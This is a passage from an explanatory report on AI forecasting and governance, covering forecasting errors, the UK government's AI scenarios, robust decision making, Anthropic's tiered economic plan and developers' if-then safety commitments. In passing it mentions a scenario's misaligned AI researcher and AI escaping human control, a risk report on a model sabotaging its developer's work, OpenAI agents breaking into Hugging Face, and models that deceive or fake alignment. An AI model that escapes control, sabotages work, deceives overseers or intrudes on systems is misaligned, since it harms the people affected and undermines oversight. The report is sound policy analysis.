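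Suppose a story about AI has ten steps, and each is 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened. Every step sounds reasonable, but the chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. An eleventh step can only lower that chance. But the extra step may make the story more convincing to readers, because it explains how one event leads to another.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy and showed in a 1983 paper that professionals make it. In July 1982, they gave questions to 115 participants at a forecasting conference in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would then suspend relations. The second event can't be more likely than the first,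 because it can't happen without the first. Yet the average estimate was 0.14% for a suspension and 0.47% for an invasion followed by a suspension.

Each person in the experiment saw only one of the questions, so nobody contradicted themselves. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations that the first group had apparently not thought of. Scenarios therefore help people see how something could happen but mislead them about how likely it is. Tversky and Kahneman also found that thinking in counts partly remedies the mistake. In a question about heart attacks, 65% of people made it when they estimated percentages, but only 25% did when they estimated how many men out of 100 fitted each description. Someone reading an AI scenario could likewise ask in how many of 100 futures all of its events would happen.

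Readers can just as easily make the opposite mistake and dismiss an ending because one route to it is improbable. If three mutually exclusive stories are each 11% likely and all end with AI out of control, that ending is at least 33% likely. The estimate for each step also has to take the earlier steps into account. For instance, further rapid progress is much more likely if AI has already automated most AI research than if it hasn't.

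*AI 2027* is open to both mistakes. Its month-by-month plot is almost certain to be wrong in detail, but that is little evidence of whether AI could escape human control by some other route. Its title gives the single year its authors considered most likely for AGI when they published it, but their median dates were later.

### How AI 2027 has done so far

The story is precise enough for people to check. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares the story's quantitative predictions for 2025 with the results and finds that progress ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. AI Futures Project later raised the figure to about 75%. It judged most of its qualitative predictions to be on pace.

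The story has Agent-4, the misaligned AI researcher, at work by September 2027, 29 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, that would happen around January 2029, and at 75%, around July 2028. These dates assume that the later steps slow down in proportion. Most of the story's acceleration comes from AI taking over AI research, which the predictions for 2025 hardly tested.

The overall percentage also combines very different results. AI companies' revenue was ahead of the story, while "uplift", the amount by which AI speeds up the people developing it, was far behind. According to the AI Futures Project, this was partly because its estimate for early 2025 had been too high. A METR experiment published that July found that experienced programmers took 19% longer on their tasks when they could use AI. If the starting estimate was wrong, uplift may have grown at a decent rate from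 a lower level, and the grade is arguably too harsh. But misjudging the starting level is still a forecasting error, and this one made the takeoff look closer.

*Agents lag behind AI 2027's schedule* (2025) had already argued that AI agents were behind after three and a half months, about 13% of the way to the fully self-improving AI that the story places in June 2027. The forecasters had also disagreed among themselves. FutureSearch (2025), a forecasting company that co-wrote the timelines forecast behind the story, had predicted that superhuman coders would take about three times as long as the other forecasters thought, but the story presented only the faster schedule.

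*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025), by a physicist who writes as titotal, is the best-known criticism of the underlying model. In one version of the model, each doubling of AI's time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, infinitely many doublings take only 45 months in total. Titotal objected that the forecast then barely depends on how capable AI is at the start.

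For example, going from a horizon of one hour to one of 16,384 hours, about eight years of full-time work, requires 14 doublings and takes 35 months. If AI instead starts a thousand times lower, with a horizon of 3.5 seconds, it needs 24 doublings but takes only 41 months, because the last ten are so quick. A forecast ought to move back by more than half a year if AI turns out to be a thousand times less capable than assumed.

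A person who can manage a one-year project can probably manage a two-year one, so later doublings may require fewer new skills than earlier ones. This makes it plausible that the curve bends upwards, but the forecast depends heavily on how much it bends, which this argument doesn't establish.

The team has since replaced the model. The new one predicts when an "Automated Coder" will exist, meaning AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The new model originally relied on METR's time horizons, which became unreliable once AI systems became too capable for the tasks used to measure them. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, revises the model with evidence on uplift and revenue. This moved the team's dates slightly earlier, and the team says it is somewhat more confident in them. Agreement between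 the old and new forecasts is mild reassurance at best, since the same people chose the assumptions in both.

### The British scenarios, three years on

The British government has had to revise its map, and the changes show which expectations from 2023 failed. This table pairs each original scenario with its closest successor.

| 2023 scenario | 2026 successor | Capability score | Other large changes |
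|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | 1, still 1 | Access up from 1 to 3 |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | 3, now 1 | None |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | 4, now 3 | Adoption up from 3 to 5 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | 5, still 5 | Safety down from 4 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | 5 | – |
| – | Augmented Growth | 3 | New in 2026 |

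Two capability scores went down and none went up because the team had raised the whole scale, not because it had become more pessimistic about progress. In 2023, the bottom of the capability axis meant systems that respond to requests under human oversight, but in 2026 it means systems that automate many digital tasks. The "Wild West" scenario kept the same scores for access, safety, use and cooperation, but the progress it requires, once rated as middling, now counts as slow.

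In the Government Office for Science's 2023 story for AI Disappoints, AI still struggles in 2030 with multi-step reasoning and high-quality video, and only organizations that have overcome practical obstacles use semi-autonomous agents. AI had passed this supposed low point on capability by 2026, four years early. The old high point has moved as well. In Knife's Edge, a system that a company calls AGI can work on the same task for days or weeks, and some of the experts consulted thought such an outcome implausible by 2030. In the 2026 set, even the slowest trajectory has AI completing software tasks that would take an experienced person days. (One figure describes how long the machine works and the other how long a person would need, so the two don't match exactly.)

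The rest of AI Disappoints has aged better. In it, old computer systems and a lack of skills hold businesses back, and many people notice little change in their lives. About one British firm in four uses AI in 2026, and in those firms fewer than a third of employees do. The story also includes an "AI bust" and a brief financial crisis in 2025, which didn't happen. Slow Burn now has a market correction in 2028. A forecast of a crash is unreliable if the date keeps moving back, though preparing for one may still be sensible.

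Expectations for robots, by contrast, fell. In the 2023 version of AI Disrupts the Workforce, self-driving vehicles and robots put many people out of work by 2030. Its successor is mainly about people who work at computers, and robots in it are uncommon outside industry. Compared with the earlier versions, the revised scenarios have AI advancing faster at computer work and more slowly in the physical world.

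### Where forecasters were too slow and too fast

Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated how quickly AI would master tests with clear answers. In August 2021, professional forecasters working for the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt predicted that the best AI would solve 12.7% of the problems in the mathematics benchmark MATH by June 2022, but it solved 50.3%. In a 2022 tournament held by the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%. AI reached gold-medal standard in July 2025.

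A single surprise of this kind proves little, because events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen. Repeated errors in the same direction are more serious. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is still substantially underestimating progress. It also finds that when experts and superforecasters disagree, the experts usually predict more progress. Superforecasters' good general record has evidently not been enough to correct for how unusual AI's recent progress is.

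Forecasts about work have more often predicted change too early. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because within five years AI would read scans better than they could. A decade later, hospitals still employ radiologists, whose job includes much more than reading scans. A hospital that followed his advice would now be short of staff, even though he was right that AI would become good at that task.

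Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, which predicted AGI by 2027, has a mixed record so far. A scorecard with the same main title, *Situational Awareness* (2026), grades eight of its major predictions and finds three on track, one clearly wrong, two open and two too early to judge. The wrong one was that open models would fade. That matters because Aschenbrenner's plan relies on America keeping a lead, which is harder if anyone can download a model nearly as good as the best. The British map did better here because it did not commit to one outcome. Two of its five scenarios from 2023 had the most open access possible, so an official who used the whole set would at least have considered that possibility.

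The pattern has exceptions, such as revenue, which grew faster than *AI 2027* predicted, and people remember striking failures better than dull successes. Still, the record gives some reason to take seriously a future in which AI is extremely capable but most workplaces change slowly. The British set of scenarios from 2026 no longer includes such a future.

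## How should we act without knowing the branch?

Forecasts of AI have been wrong in both directions, so a plan that works in only one branch is a gamble. A government can instead choose robust measures, which do acceptably well in every branch it considers. It can plan drastic measures but take them only when a trigger is met, meaning a measurable condition fixed in advance. It can also avoid irreversible steps.

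### Three choices and two branches

Suppose AI changes little over the next ten years in a slow branch but becomes dangerous within three years in a fast branch. A government can wait, restrict AI now, or prepare restrictions and impose them only if a trigger occurs. The scores in this table are invented, and higher is better.

| Choice | Slow branch | Fast branch | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
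| Wait | 10 | −100 | 140 |
| Restrict now | −20 | 40 | 30 |
| Prepare, with a trigger | 5 | 20 | 20 |

In the slow branch, preparing scores lower than waiting because the government pays inspectors who find little to inspect. In the fast branch, it scores lower than restricting now because the restrictions start later. Preparing can therefore be the best choice only for a government that doesn't know which branch it is in.

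If *p* is the probability of the fast branch, the expected values are:

- Wait: 10 − 110*p*
- Restrict now: −20 + 60*p*
- Prepare: 5 + 15*p*

Preparing is better than waiting if *p* is above 4%, and better than restricting now if *p* is below 56%. An official who puts the fast branch at 10% and a colleague who puts it at 50% can therefore both support preparing.

Officials who can't agree even on a rough probability can compare regrets instead. A choice's regret in a branch is the gap between its result and the best result available there. Waiting scores −100 in the fast branch, where restricting would have scored 40, so its regret there is 140. Preparing has the lowest maximum regret across the branches, at 20.

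Other payoffs can change this result. Suppose the trigger has an even chance of failing in the fast branch, and failure is as bad as waiting. The average score for preparing in that branch falls from 20 to −40. Preparing then has the highest expected value only if *p* is between about 8% and 24%. Its maximum regret rises to 80, so restricting now becomes the option with the lowest maximum regret. Restrictions that do less harm in the slow branch have a similar effect. If the trigger were reliable but restricting now scored −2 in the slow branch instead of −20, its maximum regret would be only 12, and it would have a higher expected value than preparing once *p* exceeded 26%.

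Adding an option to the list can also change which of the existing policies has the smallest greatest regret. Suppose we add a worldwide shutdown of AI that scores −300 in the slow branch and 60 in the fast one. By expected value, the shutdown is the best choice only if the fast branch is more than 93% likely. But adding it raises the best available score in the fast branch to 60, which increases the greatest regret of preparing to 40. The greatest regret of restricting now is still 30, so restricting now becomes the preferred policy, although neither policy's scores have changed. Anyone who uses regret to choose a policy should therefore consider who wrote the list of options.

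### Testing a plan against hundreds of futures

Real plans face more than two branches. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) explains robust decision making, a method the research organization RAND uses when people don't know, or can't agree on, how actions lead to consequences or how likely events are. Analysts begin with a plan instead of a forecast. They run a computer model of the plan under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, find out what the failures have in common, change the plan and test it again. They can then tell a decision-maker what she would have to believe to prefer a different plan. In the invented example, she would have to believe the probability is below 4% or above 56%.

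RAND used the method for the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, which supplies water in Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan was to increase its use of groundwater by 75% and of recycled water by 600%, but the plan didn't consider climate change. RAND tested it in 200 cases with different assumptions about the climate, costs and how well the agency would carry it out. A case counted as a failure if the total cost was at least 20% above the best estimate, and nearly 120 cases failed. The high costs arose only when rain and snow declined by at least 10%, at least 3% less of it soaked into the aquifers, and climate change hurt imported supplies more than expected, all in the same case.

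RAND then tested a version with the same first steps and a trigger. Every five years, the agency would compare projected supply with projected demand and act if the gap exceeded a preset threshold. Failures fell to about 30. The agency chose this version but added some recycling and water storage at the start, which reduced failures to 25. Making every improvement immediately would have prevented almost all failures, but that plan was the hardest to carry out.

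The agency can use these counts to decide what to watch for, but they are not probabilities, since nobody claimed that the 200 sets of assumptions were equally likely.

A second case suggests what can go wrong when scenarios leave out government action. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Congress guaranteed insurers against very large losses from terrorism. When it debated renewing the guarantee in 2007, two government bodies estimated that it would cost taxpayers money, assuming that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. RAND varied this assumption from no compensation to full compensation and found that the guarantee would save taxpayers money under almost any other assumption. A British department that tests a measure only against "policy off" scenarios could make the same mistake, because it would be comparing the measure with a government that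 does nothing in a crisis.

Robust decision making is harder to apply to AI. RAND had a working model of rainfall, aquifers and demand, but nobody has a comparable model of how a restriction in one country changes a race between several. Water supplies also change slowly enough for checks every five years. If AI's time horizon keeps doubling every seven months, it will grow about 380-fold between checks.

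The method's questions are still useful without a computer model. Two of them, from slides in the U.S. Climate Resilience Toolkit, are which actions people need to take now to keep future options open and which they can postpone. A developer that keeps a model's weights private this year can publish them next year, but it can't take back published weights once thousands of people have copies. Waiting does mean that researchers and small companies lose a year of using the model. A government's capacity to act also keeps options open. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) recommends that regulators have the resources to act early and expand what they do as conditions change.

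### A plan with three levels of unemployment

Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (June 2026) proposes a plan of this kind for American workers. Some measures are meant to be useful whatever happens, such as better statistics on AI and jobs, a small government unit to interpret them, and computer systems that can pay unemployment benefits quickly. The others depend mainly on the unemployment rate.

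| Tier | Unemployment | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5%, with many people changing jobs | Investment accounts for all working-age adults, training grants, wage insurance, tax credits for firms that keep and redeploy workers |
| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for the worst-hit industries, relief payments, rules that slow the loss of jobs |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Lasting income support, new taxes, new ways to share the gains from AI |

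Tier 3 is for an economy that produces record output while the link between work and income breaks down. Anthropic would extend unemployment benefits automatically as conditions worsened and offer relief to people who had never qualified for them. Benefits would gradually stop depending on past wages and move towards a common floor. A former lawyer might reasonably get more than a former cleaner for a few months, but the difference is hard to defend five years after both jobs have disappeared.

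The government would also need new revenue as income shifted from labor to capital. Anthropic's candidates include a higher capital gains tax, taxes on consumption, and levies on AI measured by tokens, computing power or revenue. The money could pay for a basic income or for public funds that invest in AI, and workers could receive shares in AI companies. It could also fund jobs that are harder for AI to replace, such as those in teaching and care. If inflation or a fiscal crisis ruled out new spending, Anthropic would turn to reforms that cost the government little, such as changes to regulation or mandatory private insurance.

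Anthropic says it is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies" for raising and redistributing this money, so Tier 3 has a trigger but its planned response is incomplete.

The trigger itself also has weaknesses. Unemployment is easy to understand and the government measures it every month, but the rate doesn't show whether a shock will pass. American unemployment reached 10% in October 2009 for reasons unrelated to AI and was back at 5% six years later. "Historical peaks" is also vague, since the official monthly rate peaked at 14.8% in April 2020, but economists estimate that about 25% of workers were unemployed in 1933.

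Unemployment can also be a poor measure of the problem that Tier 3 is meant to solve. In the extreme scenario of Anthropic's economic model, unemployment reaches 11.9%, which is close to Tier 2, yet nearly all the growth goes to the owners of capital. Anthropic also tells governments to watch wages and labor's share of income, but adding a threshold for labor's share would make the plan much better at detecting the scenario that worries Anthropic most.

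### Help that can do harm

Anthropic warns that some measures suited to a temporary shock could make a lasting one worse, because they would tie income more closely to employment when society may need to loosen that tie. Such measures are not robust, even if they look harmless today.

Tax credits for keeping workers fit this description. Imagine an insurance company whose AI can do the work of 1,000 claims clerks. A credit makes it cheaper to keep the clerks and give them other roles. If demand for their work recovers within two years, the clerks have kept their income and the company has kept their experience. If demand never recovers, then ten years later the government could still be paying for jobs with little to do, while clerks whose employer went bankrupt get nothing. By then, companies and workers would have planned around the credit and would fight to keep it.

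Anthropic expects some measures in Tiers 1 and 2 to be phased out if conditions move towards Tier 3. But a government has to decide whether to phase them out before it can be sure that the shock is permanent. An expiry date would help, because the credit would end unless Congress voted to keep it.

Other measures are easier to adapt. Unemployment benefits can be based on previous wages during a short shock and switch to the same minimum for everyone if it lasts. Investment accounts help in both cases because they don't depend on having a job, but they need time to grow. At 5% a year, $1,000 grows to about $2,650 in 20 years but only $1,280 in five, which is why Anthropic wants to start the accounts before any disruption is visible. Wage insurance is harder to adapt because it only tops up the pay of people who have found another job, yet Anthropic would expand it in Tier 3.

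An earlier list, Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (2025), sorted nine ideas into groups for nearly all scenarios, moderate scenarios and fast-moving ones. It had no numerical triggers, and Anthropic did not necessarily endorse the ideas. The group for nearly all scenarios included tax incentives for retaining and retraining workers, mainly by making training costs easier to deduct. That carries less risk than paying companies to keep workers. But the list didn't include June's warning that support tied to employment could backfire.

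The same group included faster permits for data centers and power plants. This policy is questionable in a fast branch, where quicker construction would make the disruption come sooner.

Anthropic changed the timing of two other ideas between October and June. In October, it listed public stakes in AI companies among its ideas for fast-moving scenarios, but by June its Tier 1 ideas included accounts that could hold AI shares. It moved taxes on tokens or computing power later, from moderate scenarios to Tier 3. There are economic reasons to delay a tax that discourages people from using a helpful technology, but the delay also benefits Anthropic because it sells tokens.

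### If a model can do this, then the developer must do that

AI companies use triggers too, but theirs depend on what a model can do. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) gives the example of a model that advises people on making chemical or biological weapons. The user in the example has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spare, but no relevant expertise. If the model would give that person a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon, the developer must offer it only in a form that reliably prevents determined people from getting the advice, and must store it where terrorists are very unlikely to steal it. A developer that can't meet both conditions should not release the model or even keep it.

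Nobody can test the capability directly, since that would involve releasing a weapon. Testers therefore use easier tasks, such as answering biology questions or doing laboratory work with a harmless substitute. A model that fails the easier task is unlikely to be dangerous, but passing doesn't establish that a model is dangerous. Karnofsky suggests leaving a buffer by starting precautions when a model gets close to the threshold.

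An if-then commitment resembles the "prepare" row of the invented example. Someone who thinks AI will never help with such weapons can accept the commitment, because it would then require little beyond running the tests. Karnofsky points out that such commitments suit sudden catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents, so they would do little about a gradual loss of jobs.

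Karnofsky disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president and had a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. He also said voluntary commitments would not be enough in the long run. If-then commitments are now a key part of developers' safety frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Two events in 2026 tested these commitments.

The first test was GPT-6 Astra. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level on OpenAI's scale for cybersecurity. A model at this level can find unknown flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating on September 1, and the company's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's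 broad release two days later.

The rating led to stricter isolation, encryption of saved copies and monitoring of the model's tool use, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI also restricted access to Astra's strongest cyber abilities. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may interrupt legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

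But the trigger no longer leads to the response Karnofsky described in 2024. OpenAI's rules then let it release a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and keep developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower. In 2026, the Critical level required stronger safeguards during development and before release. Astra went from a possible Critical rating to broad release in 27 days.

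The second test was Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on February 24, separates what the company will do on its own from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic will keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse whatever its rivals do. Its strictest standards, including security strong enough to stop most government hackers from stealing a model, are now recommendations for the industry.

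Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that Karnofsky led the development of this version. They add that 11 other companies had adopted frameworks like Anthropic's since 2023, so other developers may copy the change.

### Do triggers fire too late?

Older triggers have a discouraging record. Since 1970, an American program has extended unemployment benefits when a state's unemployment is high. Anthropic's economic framework notes that the program's triggers can fire late and unevenly, and that Congress has repeatedly had to pass emergency extensions. If a government struggles to base a reliable trigger on a statistic it has collected for decades, AI companies are unlikely to get new and disputed tests right at the first attempt.

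A buffer helps only if it is big enough. Suppose a dangerous skill doubles every four months, and a company tests for it every six months and then needs three months to install safeguards. The skill could grow almost fivefold in those nine months, so the company would have to act when the skill was at about a fifth of the dangerous level. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, but the company later admitted that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer and that it couldn't predict buffers with confidence. In October 2024, it replaced the requirement with a more general one and lengthened the interval between full tests from three months to six.

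A threshold can also miss the danger that arrives first. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, before OpenAI had placed any model at the Critical level.

The forum post *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* imagines the conditions that people might have set in 2020 for pausing AI, such as a model that appears deceptive or pretends to be aligned. It argues that AI has already met or nearly met these conditions, so companies should pause now. One reply is that people in 2020 would have chosen poor conditions, because a weak model can deceive a tester without endangering anyone. That may be true, but a company can say the same about any condition it would rather not honor. A commitment is harder to escape if it states the harm it is meant to prevent, because critics can then ask whether that harm has become less likely.

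OpenAI's August announcement offers a better answer to the objection that a response would come too late. The company acted because it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical, without waiting for proof, and on the same day it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened controls. Governments could also automate more of their response, as Anthropic suggests for unemployment benefits, so that nobody has to pass a law after the trigger is met. Neither approach helps if the whole plan is out of date. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* concedes that AI may advance so quickly that some of the company's economic proposals become inadequate before anyone can implement them.

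### Who decides when a model crosses the line?

A company that has promised to stop at a threshold has an incentive not to find that its model has reached it. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this incentive as one reason for changing its policy. Vague wording makes the problem worse. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) finds that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" in their commitments to pause, and that they often put off deciding which safeguards a threshold requires.

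The timing of Anthropic's change illustrates the difficulty. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic (2026) said that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached its threshold for automating the work of a junior AI researcher, but that this was becoming hard to rule out and the judgment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, its new policy removed that threshold. The remaining threshold, AI that could compress two years of past AI progress into one, is much more demanding. Anthropic did publish a report on the risk of Opus 4.6 sabotaging its work, so it hadn't ignored the problem. But outsiders couldn't tell whether it dropped the old threshold because it had found a better one or because the old one had become inconvenient.

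OpenAI declared that its own model, Astra, had crossed the threshold, which seems to count against the objection. But the declaration delayed the release very little, and it also advertised the model's capabilities. A company can be honest about a trigger when the consequences are mild. If the consequence were a year without a new product, someone outside the company would have to measure the model.

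Unemployment statistics already work roughly like this. The Bureau of Labor Statistics measures unemployment but doesn't pay the benefits that a high figure triggers. Even that separation needs protection. President Trump dismissed the bureau's head in August 2025 after a weak jobs report.

Anthropic now publishes risk reports every three to six months, but version 3.0 requires external review of them only in narrow circumstances. Williams and Freund say the company is still largely "grading its own homework". In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, the power to request external reviews. This is an improvement, but the trust is part of Anthropic's own governance, and a regulator would be more independent.

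### What if rivals don't wait?

Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge was that one company pausing alone might make the world less safe. The least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match that model. It also promises to delay if necessary to match its competitors' safeguards, provided it has strong evidence that all those competitors can make a strong case for safety.

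Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies. Under the old policy, it started from strict safeguards and could relax them if a rival was careless, but under the new one it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if it has evidence about its rivals. As a result, when nobody knows what the rivals are doing, the default is now to proceed rather than to be cautious.

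Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Williams and Freund were also critical at first, but came to think that an honest policy was better than a pledge Anthropic probably wouldn't have kept. Anthropic clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, and in August it paused some of its riskier training. So a company can pause without a pledge, but its rivals and the public can't plan on it doing so when it is free not to.

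Other companies also tie their thresholds to what rivals do. Meta's threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a threat. Suppose one company releases a model that can help with a cyberattack, and Meta then builds an equally dangerous one. Meta's threshold doesn't apply because its model isn't unique, and the first company can point to Meta when it relaxes its own safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* reports concern that such rules could weaken standards across the industry. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, replies that fixed thresholds could put careful companies at a disadvantage.

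A shared trigger would solve this problem for companies under the same government. Anthropic applies that reasoning to jobs in its economic framework. It says any firm that slows down alone "simply cedes the market", so it wants rules on the pace of job displacement to apply to everyone. In March, Williams and Freund thought Anthropic's own logic meant it should also be doing more to support regulation of dangerous capabilities. In June, Anthropic proposed giving the government authority to block dangerous deployments.

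Covering companies in other countries would require a treaty. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* discusses one in which the most powerful countries agree in advance to act if AI reaches a dangerous capability. Countries that disagree about whether this will ever happen could still sign, and each would have a reason to check that the others complied. However, they might race to the threshold and find that they can't stop there. They would have a better chance of stopping if they tested their inspections well before anyone got close, when a failed inspection would not yet be an emergency.
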